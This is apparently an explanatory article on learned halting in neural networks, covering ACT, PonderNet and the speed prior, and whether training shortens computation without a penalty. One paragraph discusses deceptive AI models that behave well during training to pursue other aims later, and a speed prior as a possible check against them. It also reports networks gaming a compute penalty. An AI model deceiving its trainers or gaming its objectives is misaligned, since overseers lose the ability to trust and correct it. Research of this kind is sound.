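# Learned halting in neural networks, and whether training reduces computation without being told to

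## Networks that decide when to stop computing

In learned halting, a neural network learns how many steps of computation to run on an input before it gives an answer. A step is one application of a repeated part of the network. Most networks use the same amount of computation for every input, which their designers set in advance. A network with learned halting has a small extra unit, the halting gate, that outputs a number between 0 and 1 after each step. An exit rule determines from these numbers when the network stops.

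Engineers use learned halting mainly to save time and energy, but it also bears on the more theoretical question of whether training favours quick solutions over slow ones that work just as well. Designers usually add a penalty to the training objective that grows with the number of steps (the best-known version is the "ponder cost"), so it is obvious why training would shorten the computation. Without the penalty, it is much less obvious why this would happen, and researchers have made opposite claims about whether it does.

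### How training works

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training uses a loss, a number that measures how bad the network's answers are on example data. Gradient descent calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. Weight decay, a common addition, also shrinks the weights slightly towards zero at each update.

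Gradient descent can only adjust quantities on which the loss depends smoothly. The number of steps is a whole number and doesn't vary smoothly, so a designer who wants the network to learn it has to control it through a value that does. The usual choice is the output of the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number z, called the logit, into a value between 0 and 1. A logit of 0 gives 0.5, a logit of 1 gives about 0.73, and a logit of −1 gives about 0.27. From the sigmoid's outputs over successive steps, one can calculate a halting distribution, which gives the probability that the network stops at each step.

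This literature often uses three measures from information theory. Cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct answer, so a confident mistake produces a large loss and a confident correct answer produces almost none. Entropy, −Σ p log p, measures how spread out a distribution is, and it is zero when all the probability is on one outcome. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p log(p/q), measures how far a distribution p is from a reference distribution q, and it is zero only when the two match.

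### Fixed and variable computation

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, handles text as tokens (short words or fragments of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers. Kaplan (2026), in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, gives the example of a 28-layer model that runs all 28 layers for every token it produces. The word "the" in the middle of a stock phrase takes as much computation as the last digit of a calculation. Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, similarly objected that earlier architectures required the experimenter to set the amount of computation beforehand, although the difficulty of a problem has little to do with the length of its statement. Using the same amount of computation for every token does have a practical advantage, because current hardware runs fastest on computations of known size, as Raposo,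 Ritter and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mixture-of-Depths*.

A network can vary how much it computes by applying the same block of layers a variable number of times. Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Transformers*, built a transformer that does this and gave each position in the text its own halting gate. Once a position halts, the network copies its state forward unchanged until all the other positions have halted or reached the step limit. On a set of simple reading-comprehension tasks, the model ran an average of 2.3 steps when the answer depended on one supporting fact, 3.1 when it depended on two and 3.8 when it depended on three.

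Researchers now call such models looped transformers. Looping lets the amount of computation change independently of the number of parameters, as *Looped World Models* (2026) notes in its survey of the field. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) loops only the middle layers and keeps some layers at either end unshared. Its models with two, four and eight repetitions have about 61, 41 and 31 percent of the parameters of an unlooped model of the same width.

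Weight sharing also changes training. In an ordinary stack, each layer has its own weights and receives its own update, but a loop uses the same weights at every step, so their gradient is the sum of the contributions from all the steps. According to *DeepLoop* (2026), the resulting update can be up to R times larger over R steps if those contributions point the same way. An update that improves the tenth step therefore also changes the second, which may improve or get worse.

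A network can also keep the ordinary stack of layers but exit it early. *BranchyNet* (2017) attaches small classifiers to intermediate layers of an image-recognition network, so that easy images can exit at a side branch while hard ones continue. As *DistrEE* (2025) describes the exit rule, the network computes the entropy of the side branch's prediction and stops if it is below a preset threshold. Low entropy means that one label is much more probable than the others. Kaplan's rule for language models is similar but uses the probability of the most probable token.

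The remaining option is to skip updates along the way. A recurrent network reads a sequence one element at a time and updates an internal state after each. *Skip RNN* (Campos, Jou and colleagues, 2017) added a gate that either updates the state or copies it forward unchanged. *Dynamic Neural Networks* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2021), a survey, describes the same idea applied to layers, where a gate of 0 or 1 multiplies a layer's contribution. When the gate is 0, the network need not compute the layer. These families have begun to merge. The method in *Skip a Layer or Loop It?* (2026) lets a language model both skip and reuse layers.

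These designs can show what training favours only if the gradient of the loss reaches whatever controls the stopping time and the stopping time is free to change. Kaplan freezes the model and picks the threshold afterwards, so the stopping time plays no part in training the network. Raposo and colleagues train a router that chooses which tokens pass through a block, but they set the number of tokens in advance, so training cannot reduce the total computation. Even when both conditions are met, a good score doesn't show that the network computed less. *Dynamic Parameterization Is Not Dynamic Inference* (2026) reasonably argues that claims about adaptive depth need evidence about the depth that actually ran.

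### The speed prior

A speed prior is a preference, among solutions that fit the data equally well, for those that need less computation. The name comes from a more specific idea, which builds on a method Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s for predicting any sequence of symbols. His method considers every computer program that could have produced the sequence so far and gives each program p a weight of 2^(−|p|), where |p| is its length in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simple explanations dominate. The weight doesn't depend on running time, so a short program keeps its full weight even if it would take longer than the age of the universe to run.

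The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber worked out the Speed Prior in a report, *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, and published it in 2002. Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, restates it as a measure of simplicity based on the fastest way of describing an object instead of the shortest. It rests on the postulate that the total prior probability of everything that no method can compute within time t is at most inversely proportional to t.

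Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, give a variant that is easier to read. The weight of a program p that produces the data x is

2^(−|p|) / t(p, x),

where t(p, x) is the time the program takes, and the prior probability of x is the sum of these weights over all programs that produce it. A program that runs twice as long loses half its weight, exactly the penalty for one more bit of length. Take a 20-bit program that needs 1,000 steps and a 25-bit program that needs 10. On length alone the shorter program wins by 32 to 1. Once time counts, the longer and faster one comes out ahead, by about 3 to 1.

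Filan and colleagues prove that their variant has the two properties that gave Schmidhuber's original its name. The first is the postulate above. The second is that if some program generates a sequence at a certain speed, the combined weight of all much slower programs approaches zero by comparison as the sequence grows.

The speed prior theorems are about weightings over programs with different lengths and running times. Gradient descent instead adjusts the weights of one network whose structure someone has already chosen, so the theorems do not apply to it. People who ask whether neural network training has a speed prior are using the term loosely.

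Researchers in AI alignment, who work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, took up the idea because they worried about deceptive models, which behave well during training in order to pursue other objectives later. *Deception I ain't got time for that*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that planning the deception takes computation that a model simply doing the task does not need, so a training process that favours fast programs may help to keep deceptive ones from being selected. The argument is disputed. If it is right, ordinary training would already provide some of this protection if gradient descent favours speed. If gradient descent does not, developers would have to add a preference for speed themselves.

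### The question at equal loss

Suppose a network gets the same loss whether it stops at an earlier step or a later one. If further training shifts its halting distribution towards the earlier step, and the training objective has no compute penalty or other term that rewards early answers, then gradient descent exerts what can be called native speed pressure.

Networks that learn when to stop computing allow a direct test of whether training favors speed. In an ordinary transformer, running time doesn't depend on the weights, so a preference for speed could show only indirectly, for instance in how many layers do useful work, which would have to be inferred. In a halting network, an experimenter can measure the stopping time and see how it changes when the penalty for longer computation is removed. Solutions that perform about equally well but differ in speed also seem to arise in practice.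 Graves trained small networks to tell whether a list of 64 numbers contains an odd number of ones, using 20 random starting points for each penalty level. At low penalties the number of steps varied widely between networks, and he concluded that training can find many correct solutions with very different running times.

A network limited to two steps shows what the gradient does at a tie. Let L₁ be the loss if it stops after step 1, L₂ the loss if it stops after step 2, and p = σ(z) the probability that it stops after step 1. The expected loss is pL₁ + (1 − p)L₂. Its slope with respect to the logit z is

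p(1 − p)(L₁ − L₂).

When the losses are equal, the slope is zero and gradient descent leaves the gate's logit z unchanged. The expected number of steps is 2 − p, so adding a penalty of τ per step changes the slope to p(1 − p)(L₁ − L₂ − τ), which is negative when the losses are equal. Gradient descent then raises z, and the network stops earlier.

This calculation suggests that only a penalty on computation shortens it, but doesn't settle the question because it treats L₁ and L₂ as fixed. In a real network, the updates that change the gate also change the losses, particularly when the steps share weights. Some designs, including Graves's, also average the steps' outputs instead of their losses, which gives a different formula.

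A shallower computation can also seem to tie exactly with the full one when it does not. Kaplan found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model could emit 96 percent of its tokens on arithmetic word problems from half depth, and at least 90 percent of those early tokens were among the full model's likely choices. By that measure, the upper layers look nearly unnecessary. But when Kaplan graded the final answers, three models that had each got sixty problems right at full depth got only 10 to 28 right with early exit.

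Some of the people who build these systems expect training without a penalty on computation to favour more of it. Graves writes that a network without constraints will naturally "ponder" each input for as long as possible, because this delays predictions and the errors that come with them. Han and colleagues likewise warn that a network trained on the task alone could tend to activate every available unit. Graves offers his claim as a reason for including the penalty, but the smallest penalty he tried was 0.0001, so his experiments did not test training without one.

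Other results appear to point the opposite way. Mohammed (2026), in *Adaptive Computation Depth via Learned Token Routing in Transformers*, put gates between the layers of a small language model and reported that they learned to skip 20 percent of the layer-by-layer work without a penalty on computation. He argues that the task loss itself favours turning down a layer whose contribution is noisy or redundant. But by his own formula, the untrained network already skipped about 22 percent. The gates started at about 0.27, where 0 means full computation, and averaged 0.245 after training without a penalty. Training may well have taught the gates which tokens need less computation, but on average it moved them slightly towards more.

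Campos and colleagues set their gates so that the network began by using every element of the sequence, which gives a cleaner starting point. The task was to add two marked numbers in a sequence of 50, at least 40 percent of which was irrelevant. With no penalty on updates, one common type of recurrent network (an LSTM) came to make 81.1 percent of the possible updates and another (a GRU) 97.9 percent, though the GRU's drop was within the variation between runs. A tiny penalty brought both down to roughly half, and every version still solved the task. The LSTM's drop is real, but training may not have favored less computation for its own sake. Copying a state instead of updating it also helps a recurrent network to remember, so skipping may simply have lowered the loss.

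It is also possible that training has no consistent tendency to shorten or lengthen computation, and that the stopping time follows from other design choices. Graves starts the gate with a bias towards stopping, to avoid very long computations early in training, while Mohammed starts it with a bias against stopping, so that the network does not shut down before it has learned anything. Early-exit networks are usually trained with a loss on every intermediate classifier, which directly rewards good early answers. Weight decay can also affect the gate by pulling its weights towards zero, whatever the task requires. Any of these could shorten or lengthen the computation, even if training had no tendency of its own to do either.

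## Adaptive computation time: the halting gate and the ponder cost

Most later work on learned halting starts from adaptive computation time (ACT), which Graves published in 2016. Schmidhuber had already built networks with a halting neuron, but they stopped at a simple threshold and no gradient reached the stopping time. *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* (2026) describes ACT and PonderNet, which came five years after ACT, as the two standard designs for looped language models.

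Graves designed ACT for recurrent networks. A network with ACT can update its state several times for each element of the sequence instead of once, using the same weights each time. An extra input of 0 or 1 marks the first update for each element, because otherwise the network could not distinguish a second update for the same element from the first update for an identical next element.

### From gate outputs to an answer

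After step n, the halting gate reads the network's state s_n and outputs

h_n = σ(W s_n + b),

where training adjusts the weights W and the bias b. The network keeps a running total of these outputs and stops at the first step, N, where the total reaches 1 − ε. Graves set ε to 0.01. Without this small allowance the network could never stop after one step, since a sigmoid's output is always below 1.

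The running total usually exceeds 1, so the gate outputs cannot serve directly as probabilities. ACT therefore uses h_n as the weight of every step before the last and gives the last step the remainder, R = 1 − (h_1 + … + h_(N−1)). If the gate outputs 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, the running total goes from 0.3 to 0.8 to 1.2, and the network stops after three steps. R is then 0.2, and the three steps get the weights 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2.

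The network then returns a weighted average of its outputs from all steps, 0.3y_1 + 0.5y_2 + 0.2y_3 in this example, and carries the same average of the states forward to the next element. Graves could instead have drawn one step at random according to the weights, but that would have made the gradient noisy. Averaging assumes that a point halfway between two states has a meaning halfway between theirs. He thought this was fairly safe, partly because he expected the trained network to put nearly all the weight on a single step.

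### The ponder cost and its gradient

The ponder cost of one input element is N + R, which is 3.2 in the example. Graves adds up this cost over the sequence, multiplies it by a number τ that the designer chooses, and adds the result to the loss. The designer wants to reduce N, but N is a whole number and provides no gradient. Graves therefore treats N as a constant and lets gradient descent reduce R, which varies smoothly, by raising the gate outputs before the last step. Once h_1 and h_2 add up to at least 0.99, the network no longer takes the third step.

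The cost jumps whenever N changes. If the second gate output in the example falls from 0.5 to 0.29, the running total after three steps is 0.99 and the cost is 3.41. If that gate output falls any further, a fourth step runs, the remainder drops to about 0.01, and the cost rises to about 4.01. Graves at first described the cost as smooth, then corrected this after colleagues pointed out the jumps. Ignoring the jumps does not push training in the wrong direction, because the cost always falls when a step disappears, just as it does between the jumps.

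The gradient on the gate follows from the averaging. With N fixed at 3, the output is

y = h_1 y_1 + h_2 y_2 + (1 − h_1 − h_2) y_3.

Raising h_1 slightly adds a little of y_1 and removes the same amount of y_3, so y changes at the rate y_1 − y_3. The remainder R changes at the rate −1. The same holds for the state. For every step n before the last, this gives Graves's equation

∂L̂/∂h_n = ∂L/∂y · (y_n − y_N) + ∂L/∂s · (s_n − s_N) − τ,

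where L is the loss on the task and L̂ is the loss including the ponder cost. The part with y measures whether the loss would rise or fall if some weight moved from the last step's output to step n's. The part with s measures the same for the state that the network carries forward. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so −τ always raises h_n and brings the stop closer.

When τ is zero, the gradient depends only on the differences between the steps. If step n produces the same output and state as the last step, the gradient is exactly zero, so the task loss does not move the gate towards stopping earlier or later. The earlier two-step calculation gave the same result, although it averaged losses and Graves averages outputs.

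Averaging the outputs can produce a gradient even when both steps have the same loss. This cannot happen when the output is a single number that decides between two labels, because equal loss then means equal output. With more labels, different outputs can have the same loss. Suppose there are three labels and both steps give the correct one a score of 2, but step 1 gives the wrong ones 1 and 0 and step 2 gives them 0 and 1. Each output alone has a cross-entropy loss of about 0.41, while an even blend has a loss of about 0.37. The gradient therefore moves the network towards the blend, which requires running both steps, so this effect does not push the network to stop after the first.

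The last gate output, h_N, doesn't enter the average in the equation, so its gradient is zero. If the first gate output reaches 0.99, the first step is also the last, and the gate gets no gradient from that input, from either the task loss or the ponder cost. If this happens on every input, the first output can fall below 0.99 only as a side effect of some other change, such as a change in the states the gate reads.

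Graves's equation does not support, as a general rule, his claim that an unconstrained network will ponder for as long as possible to avoid errors. The network makes one prediction for each element however many steps it takes, so taking more steps does not in itself prevent an error. *Spatially Adaptive Computation Time for Residual Networks* (Figurnov, Collins and colleagues, 2016) gives a better reason to expect long computations. More layers usually improve the output, so training on the task loss lowers the earlier gate outputs and shifts weight to the last step. Training therefore favours more steps only while they improve accuracy.

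Graves's experiments never reached τ = 0, and on his one task with real text the smallest charge was 0.001. (Eyzaguirre and Soto later trained ACT without a charge, and it stopped after an average of 3.2 steps out of a possible 12.)

Even the smallest time penalty in Graves's search, 0.0001, is not negligible. Suppose a network chooses between two labels, and an early step's output is one unit below the last step's. When the network gives the correct label a probability of 99.9 percent, the task's gradient against using the early step is 0.001, ten times the penalty. Above 99.99 percent, the penalty is stronger. Graves also trained with Adam, a form of gradient descent that divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients, so a weak but steady gradient can move a weight almost as fast as a strong one. On a task the network has already solved, a tiny penalty could therefore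 determine when the network stops, so we cannot simply extrapolate from low penalties to none.

### What Graves's networks learned

Graves used four artificial tasks and one with real text, and trained 20 networks for each value of τ. He limited the networks to 100 steps, or 20 for addition, but after training they stopped far short of the limit. On the artificial tasks he counted a sequence as wrong if any part of the answer was wrong.

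In the parity task (whether a list contains an odd number of ones), the network receives all 64 numbers at once. Between 1 and 64 of them are 1 or −1, and the rest are 0. Networks limited to one step got almost 40 percent wrong, not much better than guessing. With ACT and a τ of 0.03 or less, the average error was below 5 percent. The successful networks generally took more steps when more of the numbers were nonzero. Step counts varied most between networks at the lowest values of τ, where some networks became much slower once more than about 32 numbers were nonzero. Graves suspected that these networks had learned an inefficient method. If gradient descent strongly favored faster computation by itself, one would expect it to have eliminated such solutions over a million training iterations. But Graves gives step counts mainly for the end of training, so these networks may still have been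 getting faster.

The logic task gives the network two truth values and a chain of one to ten logical operations, such as AND and OR, to apply in order. The network also has to carry the result over to the next element of the sequence. With one step it got about 20 percent of sequences wrong, and with ACT and a τ of 0.01 or less it got almost none wrong. Many of the networks with the lowest τ took five or six steps, close to the average number of operations. Yet some used more than ten steps for a single operation. The small penalty had not removed these extra steps, though they were almost certainly unnecessary.

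In the addition task, the network reads up to five numbers of up to five digits each and outputs the running sum. ACT networks solved it at every value of τ. The number of steps rose roughly in proportion to the number of digits, and at the highest values of τ it was close to one step per digit, as in ordinary long addition.

Networks with a higher penalty on computation also learned addition from fewer examples, while on parity a lower penalty made learning faster. *Comparing Fixed and Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Fojo, Campos and Giró-i-Nieto, 2018) repeated both tasks and added networks that took the same number of steps on every element. On addition, a network with three steps, the fewest that worked, needed 997,000 training updates, while one with five needed 514,000 and one with eight needed 576,000. This is partial evidence against reading the earlier addition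 result as a sign that short computations are easier to learn, which would give training a reason to find them first.

Their ACT networks learned addition with τ at 0.01 and 0.005, but the one with τ at 0.001 averaged nearly 12 steps and failed. Training also became unstable when a network repeated its steps too many times. A higher τ may therefore have helped in Graves's experiment by preventing very long loops, and not because shorter computations are generally easier to learn. Their networks with a fixed number of steps did as well as ACT or better on both tasks, so most of ACT's advantage over a one-step network probably comes from taking several steps rather than from choosing the number separately for each input.

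In the harder sorting task, the network received between 2 and 15 numbers one at a time and then had to list their positions from the smallest number to the largest. ACT cut the error from about 12 percent to about 6 percent, but the best networks did roughly nine times as much computation as those without it. Most of the extra steps came near the end of the input, when the network had received nearly all the numbers it had to compare.

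The last task was to predict the next character in text from Wikipedia. ACT made little difference to accuracy, and the networks took few extra steps. They took them mostly at the spaces between words, but also at commas and full stops. Graves guessed that the network used these steps to predict the next word or clause.

The same text contained ID numbers, whose digits the network could not predict. Its loss was high on these digits, but it spent no additional steps on them. Extra computation therefore went where it improved the prediction, not simply where the prediction was difficult. This follows from the gradient equation. If no amount of computation helps, all the steps produce roughly the same output, so only the ponder cost is left to push the gate towards stopping. This network had a τ of 0.006. Training it on the same text with τ at zero would be a good test of native speed pressure,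 because extra steps neither help nor hurt on those digits.

### Lowering the charge without computing less

N + R is an odd quantity to penalize, but when Graves tried a more natural one, the expected number of steps, his networks learned to "cheat", as he puts it in a footnote. He treated each gate output as the probability of stopping at that step, provided the network had not already stopped. The networks set the first gate output just below the threshold, kept the following ones at zero, and raised the gate at a much later step to stop. The penalty was low because the first output counted as an almost certain stop, but the networks still ran all the steps up to the later one.

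Suppose the first gate output is 0.98 and the network stops at step 10. The expected number of steps is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 10, or 1.18. The tenth step has a weight of only 0.02 in the average, but the network can offset this by making its output vector at that step very large. If that vector is 100 times the size of the first, it contributes about twice as much to the average. The answer then comes mostly from ten steps of computation, while the network is penalized for only 1.18.

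Graves's formula, N + R, gives a ponder cost of 10.02 for the same run and a stronger gradient on the gates in between. Under the expected-steps formula, the gradient on the gate at step 5 is only 0.1τ, because the network supposedly has just a 2 percent chance of getting that far. Under N + R, the gradient is the full τ, and that gate's output needs to rise by only 0.01 for the network to stop there.

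In *Probabilistic Adaptive Computation Time*, Figurnov, Sobolev and Vetrov (2017) cite Graves's finding and propose a remedy. They draw the stopping step at random during training, using a smooth approximation that gives nearly all the weight to one step. A huge output at an unlikely step then rarely has much effect on the result, so the designer can penalize the expected number of steps.

They also derive the penalty from a prior over stopping times, in which the probability of stopping at step z is proportional to e^(−τz). When τ is 0.01, each further step is about 1 percent less probable than the one before. Like the speed prior, this prior favours fast computations, but doubling the running time does not always halve the probability. Going from 10 steps to 20 reduces it by about 10 percent, while going from 100 to 200 reduces it by about 63 percent. When τ is 0, every permitted stopping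 time is equally probable. On this view, ACT's preference for speed comes entirely from the designer's choice of prior.

Figurnov, Sobolev and Vetrov also tested Graves's expectation that networks would settle on one step. They changed the exit rule so that a network stopped as soon as a gate output exceeded 0.5 and used the output of that step alone. Networks trained with their own method were about as accurate as before. Networks trained with a version of ACT lost at least 5 percent in accuracy, so their answers depended on averaging several steps. The step with the most weight in ACT's halting distribution may therefore not give the right answer by itself.

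### Separate stopping times for words and image regions

In their universal transformer, Dehghani and colleagues keep a separate running total for each position in the text. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage from its wider context, their best model with halting took 8.2 steps on average. To check whether it did well only because it computed more, they also trained models with fixed numbers of steps. Perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the correct word a higher probability, was 142 with halting, 202 with eight fixed steps and 239 with nine. They suggest that halting improves the model by encouraging it to use fewer steps on some words. But the result is hard to use as evidence about a preference for speed because they do not state the weight of the ponder cost. On translation, halting made the model slightly worse.

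Their published code also averages the states differently from Graves's formula. Before adding the state from a new step, it multiplies the average so far by one minus that step's weight. With the weights 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 from the earlier example, the three states get final weights of 0.12, 0.4 and 0.2, which add up to 0.72 instead of 1. The gate therefore affects the size of the result even when all three states are identical, so it can still receive a gradient when the steps tie, unless a later part of the network rescales the result.

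In 2016, Figurnov and colleagues applied ACT to a residual network, an image-recognition network in which each layer adds a correction to the previous layer's output. Their network had 33 of these layers in four blocks, and each block had its own stopping time. In the spatial version, each position in the image also has its own stopping time. Once a position stops, the network copies its values forward while neighbouring positions continue. The ponder cost is an average over all positions. The trained networks used more computation on regions containing objects than on the background.

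On images of the size used in training, this brought little benefit over a network with a fixed number of layers. With τ at 0.005, the spatial version and a fixed network with about the same amount of computation both classified 75.6 percent of images correctly. On larger images, the spatial version classified 78.4 percent correctly, compared with 77.6 percent for the fixed network. The version with one stopping time per block was slightly worse than the fixed network in most comparisons.

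Unlike Graves's steps, the layers of a residual network have separate weights, which caused a new problem. The last layers in a block ran rarely or contributed little to its output, so they received little training and remained poor. Using them then added more to the ponder cost than it gained in accuracy, and the network stopped using them altogether. Figurnov and colleagues call these layers dead residual units, and avoided them by starting from an already trained network and setting the gates so that it used the late layers at first. Early stopping may therefore mean that later layers are of no use, or that the network stopped using them before training could make them useful. This cannot happen in the same way in Graves's recurrent networks, because training any step also trains the weights that later steps use.

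### How well the charge controls the number of steps

Graves warned that his networks were quite sensitive to τ and that he knew of no obvious way to choose it. Later results are more confusing. In *Differentiable Adaptive Computation Time for Visual Reasoning* (Eyzaguirre and Soto, 2020), a recurrent network answers questions about images, and changing τ hardly affected how long ACT ran. The table shows the average number of steps this network took on photographs, with a limit of four, next to results from the experiments above. For the residual network, the table shows the number of layers used in the largest block, which has 23.

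| τ | Parity (Fojo and colleagues) | Addition (Fojo and colleagues) | Residual network, one stopping time per block (Figurnov and colleagues) | Questions about photographs (Eyzaguirre and Soto) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 (task not solved) | 1.01 (task not solved) | – | – |
| 0.01 | 1.81 | 5.08 | 3.3 | 1.99 |
| 0.005 | 2.03 | 6.74 | 5.9 | – |
| 0.001 | 2.04 | 11.91 (task not solved) | 13.7 | 2.26 |
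| 0.0005 | – | – | 17.9 | – |
| 0.0001 | – | – | – | 2.31 |

In the residual network, computation rose steadily as the penalty on it was lowered, and accuracy rose with it from 73.1 to 75.4 percent. This is what one would expect if training balanced the penalty against the benefit of further layers. On parity, where two steps are enough, the average stayed at about two when the penalty fell from 0.005 to 0.001, so there is no sign there that the network used as many steps as it could. But a gate with Graves's starting bias also begins at two steps, so there may have been little reason for training to change it.

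More steps barely helped on the questions about photographs, where networks with two, three and four fixed steps all got about 77.5 percent right. But Eyzaguirre and Soto found that ACT's step count was just as insensitive to the ponder cost on a set of artificial images, where more steps did improve accuracy. They attribute this to ACT forcing its weights to add up to 1, which they think makes the gradient a poor source of information about the number of steps. Their own method runs every step during training and stops early only afterwards, and its step count did respond to the ponder cost.

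In large language models, the problem has been the opposite. *LT2* (2026), which introduces a family of looped transformers, reports that a small change in τ could switch a model from stopping after one step on every token to always running to the step limit. The average number of steps could also shift suddenly during training. Part of the explanation may be that, under Graves's equation, a gate that stops after one step everywhere no longer receives a gradient. Also, when the tokens in a batch stop at different times, the hardware either waits for the last one, which cancels the savings, or needs specialised software. *LT2* instead uses a fixed number of steps for pre-training. *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026) describes a general trend of leaving ACT out of universal transformers.

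Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), who developed PonderNet, also found ACT unstable and too sensitive to τ. They add that the gradient of the ponder cost is biased because it passes only through the last step. This matches Graves's equations, in which the remainder R, the last step's weight, is the only part of the cost that has a gradient. PonderNet drops the remainder and treats the gate outputs as probabilities of stopping. It averages the steps' losses instead of their outputs, so a network can no longer avoid the ponder cost by making a late output very large.

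## PonderNet and Ouro: stopping times with a prior

ACT penalises the network for each step it takes. The later designs PonderNet and Ouro instead train the halting distribution to stay close to a fixed prior over stopping times. PonderNet's prior favours early steps, while Ouro's gives every step the same probability. Either prior can shorten a network's computation, so anyone testing whether training reduces computation without being told to has to work out how much of the reduction comes from the prior.

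### PonderNet's halting distribution and loss

Banino and colleagues treat the gate's output after step n, λ_n, as the probability that the network stops there if it has not stopped already. The probability of stopping at exactly step n is therefore

p_n = λ_n (1 − λ_1)(1 − λ_2) … (1 − λ_(n−1)).

With the gate outputs from the earlier ACT example (0.3, 0.5 and 0.4), the network stops after step 1 with probability 0.3, after step 2 with probability 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, and after step 3 with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.14. The remaining 0.21 is the probability of stopping at a later step. If the limit is three steps, step 3's probability rises by that amount to 0.35.

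During training, the network runs many steps on each input, and every step gives its own answer with its own loss L_n. The total loss is

Σ p_n L_n + β KL(p ‖ p_G),

where p_G is the prior and β sets how strongly training pulls the halting distribution towards it. After training, the network makes a random draw at each step, stops with probability λ_n, and returns that step's answer alone, so every step that might be the last has to give a usable answer.

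The first part of the loss extends the two-step calculation from the introduction. For the gate's logit at step n, its slope is

S_n λ_n (1 − λ_n)(L_n − V_n),

where S_n is the probability of reaching step n and V_n is the average loss if the network goes on. As before, the slope is zero at a tie, so any pull on the gate there must come from the prior or from updates that change the losses.

### The compute charge inside a geometric prior

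PonderNet uses a geometric prior, in which each step's probability is 1 − λ_p times that of the step before. Without a step limit, the prior's mean is 1/λ_p, so a λ_p of 0.1 corresponds to ten steps. Figurnov, Sobolev and Vetrov had used the same family of priors, with e^(−τ) as the factor. Banino and colleagues prefer λ_p to Graves's τ because a designer can interpret it as a number of steps. They also want the prior to give every step some probability so that the network keeps exploring different stopping times.

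They write that they do not explicitly minimise the number of steps, and that the pressure to compute efficiently "happens naturally as a form of Occam's razor". Taken literally, this would be a claim of native speed pressure. But for a geometric prior, the KL term works out as

KL(p ‖ p_G) = −H(p) + (E[n] − 1) · log(1/(1 − λ_p)) + a constant,

where H(p) is the entropy of the halting distribution and E[n] is the expected number of steps. The first term rewards spreading the probability over several steps and has no preference between early and late ones. The second is an ordinary compute charge of β log(1/(1 − λ_p)) per step. With the β of 0.01 used for PonderNet, this comes to about 0.001 per step when λ_p is 0.1 and 0.023 when it is 0.9, which is within the range of penalties that Graves tried. PonderNet's preference for short computations therefore needs no Occam's razor to explain it.

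One can also calculate where the charge and the task loss balance. If the losses stayed fixed and the gate could produce any distribution for each input, the total loss would be lowest when

p_n is proportional to p_G(n) · e^(−L_n/β).

When all steps have the same loss, the best halting distribution is the prior. When the losses differ, β determines how strongly the distribution favors steps with lower loss. With β at 0.01, lowering a step's loss by 0.01 makes that step about 2.7 times as probable relative to the others, and lowering it by 0.05 makes it about 150 times as probable.

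### How much PonderNet depends on its prior

Banino and colleagues compared PonderNet with ACT on Graves's parity task, with lists of 64 numbers and a limit of 20 steps. PonderNet was more accurate and used fewer steps. They tried ten values of λ_p, and PonderNet failed only at 0.9, where the prior's mean is about 1.1 steps. ACT solved the task at only a few of the 20 values of τ they tried, one of which was zero, and its results varied widely between runs. Graves's ACT networks did much better over nearly the same range of τ, but with a limit of 100 steps. Some of ACT's poor results here may therefore come from the set-up.

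The formula for the best distribution shows why most priors did so little harm. A step that does no better than chance on parity has a loss of about 0.69, while a step that has solved it has a loss near zero. With β at 0.01, that difference multiplies the better step's relative probability by e^69, which no prior in the experiment could outweigh. The failure at 0.9 probably happened earlier in training. Before the network has learned anything, all steps have the same loss, so only the prior moves the gate, putting 90 percent of the probability on step 1 and 9 percent on step 2. The loss at each later step then counts for so little that the network may never learn to use those steps.

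With λ_p at 0.1, the networks settled at roughly three steps, far below the prior's mean of ten. Banino and colleagues take this as a sign that the method is robust, since the network "managed to overcome" an inefficient prior. Of their results, this one looks most like native speed pressure, because the loss would be lowest with a much later average stop if all the steps from the third onwards solved the task equally well.

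There are more ordinary explanations, however. The network need not start at the prior's mean of ten steps. A gate without a bias starts with outputs near 0.5, or about two expected steps, so training may have lengthened the computation rather than shortened it. The pull towards ten steps was also weak, because the total loss is only about 0.006 higher for a geometric halting distribution with a mean of three than for one that matches the prior. If the answers got even slightly worse after many repetitions, the task loss would have kept the network at three steps. Fojo and colleagues found that very long loops made training unstable. Telling these explanations apart would require the loss at each step and the gate's starting value.

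PonderNet also handled lists with more nonzero numbers than any it had trained on. Each list had 96 numbers, with 1 to 48 of them nonzero in training and 49 to 96 in the test. PonderNet's accuracy was almost perfect, while ACT's was no better than chance. PonderNet took five steps on average, nearly twice as many as on problems like those in training. On another task, which requires linking two images through a third that the network saw paired with each of them, a transformer with PonderNet got 97.9 percent right and a universal transformer 85.6 percent.

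The prior mattered more in later work. *PALBERT* (2022) applied PonderNet's method to ALBERT, a language model that reuses its layers, and trained it with λ_p at 0.1, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.5. The choice strongly affected where the model stopped, and it also changed performance. The prior has more influence in a language model because another layer usually improves the answer only a little, whereas on parity a model goes from guessing to solving the task within a few steps. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) tried a PonderNet-style loss on binary addition. The results depended on the order of the training data, and the halting distribution often collapsed to nearly a single step, even with an entropy bonus.

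*PALBERT* also changed the exit rule. Instead of drawing the exit layer at random, it adds up the stopping probabilities and exits at the first layer where the total reaches a threshold. With random draws, almost half of the runs ended within the first ten layers, even when the last layer, layer 12, was the most probable place to stop. Ouro also uses the threshold rule.

### Ouro's uniform prior

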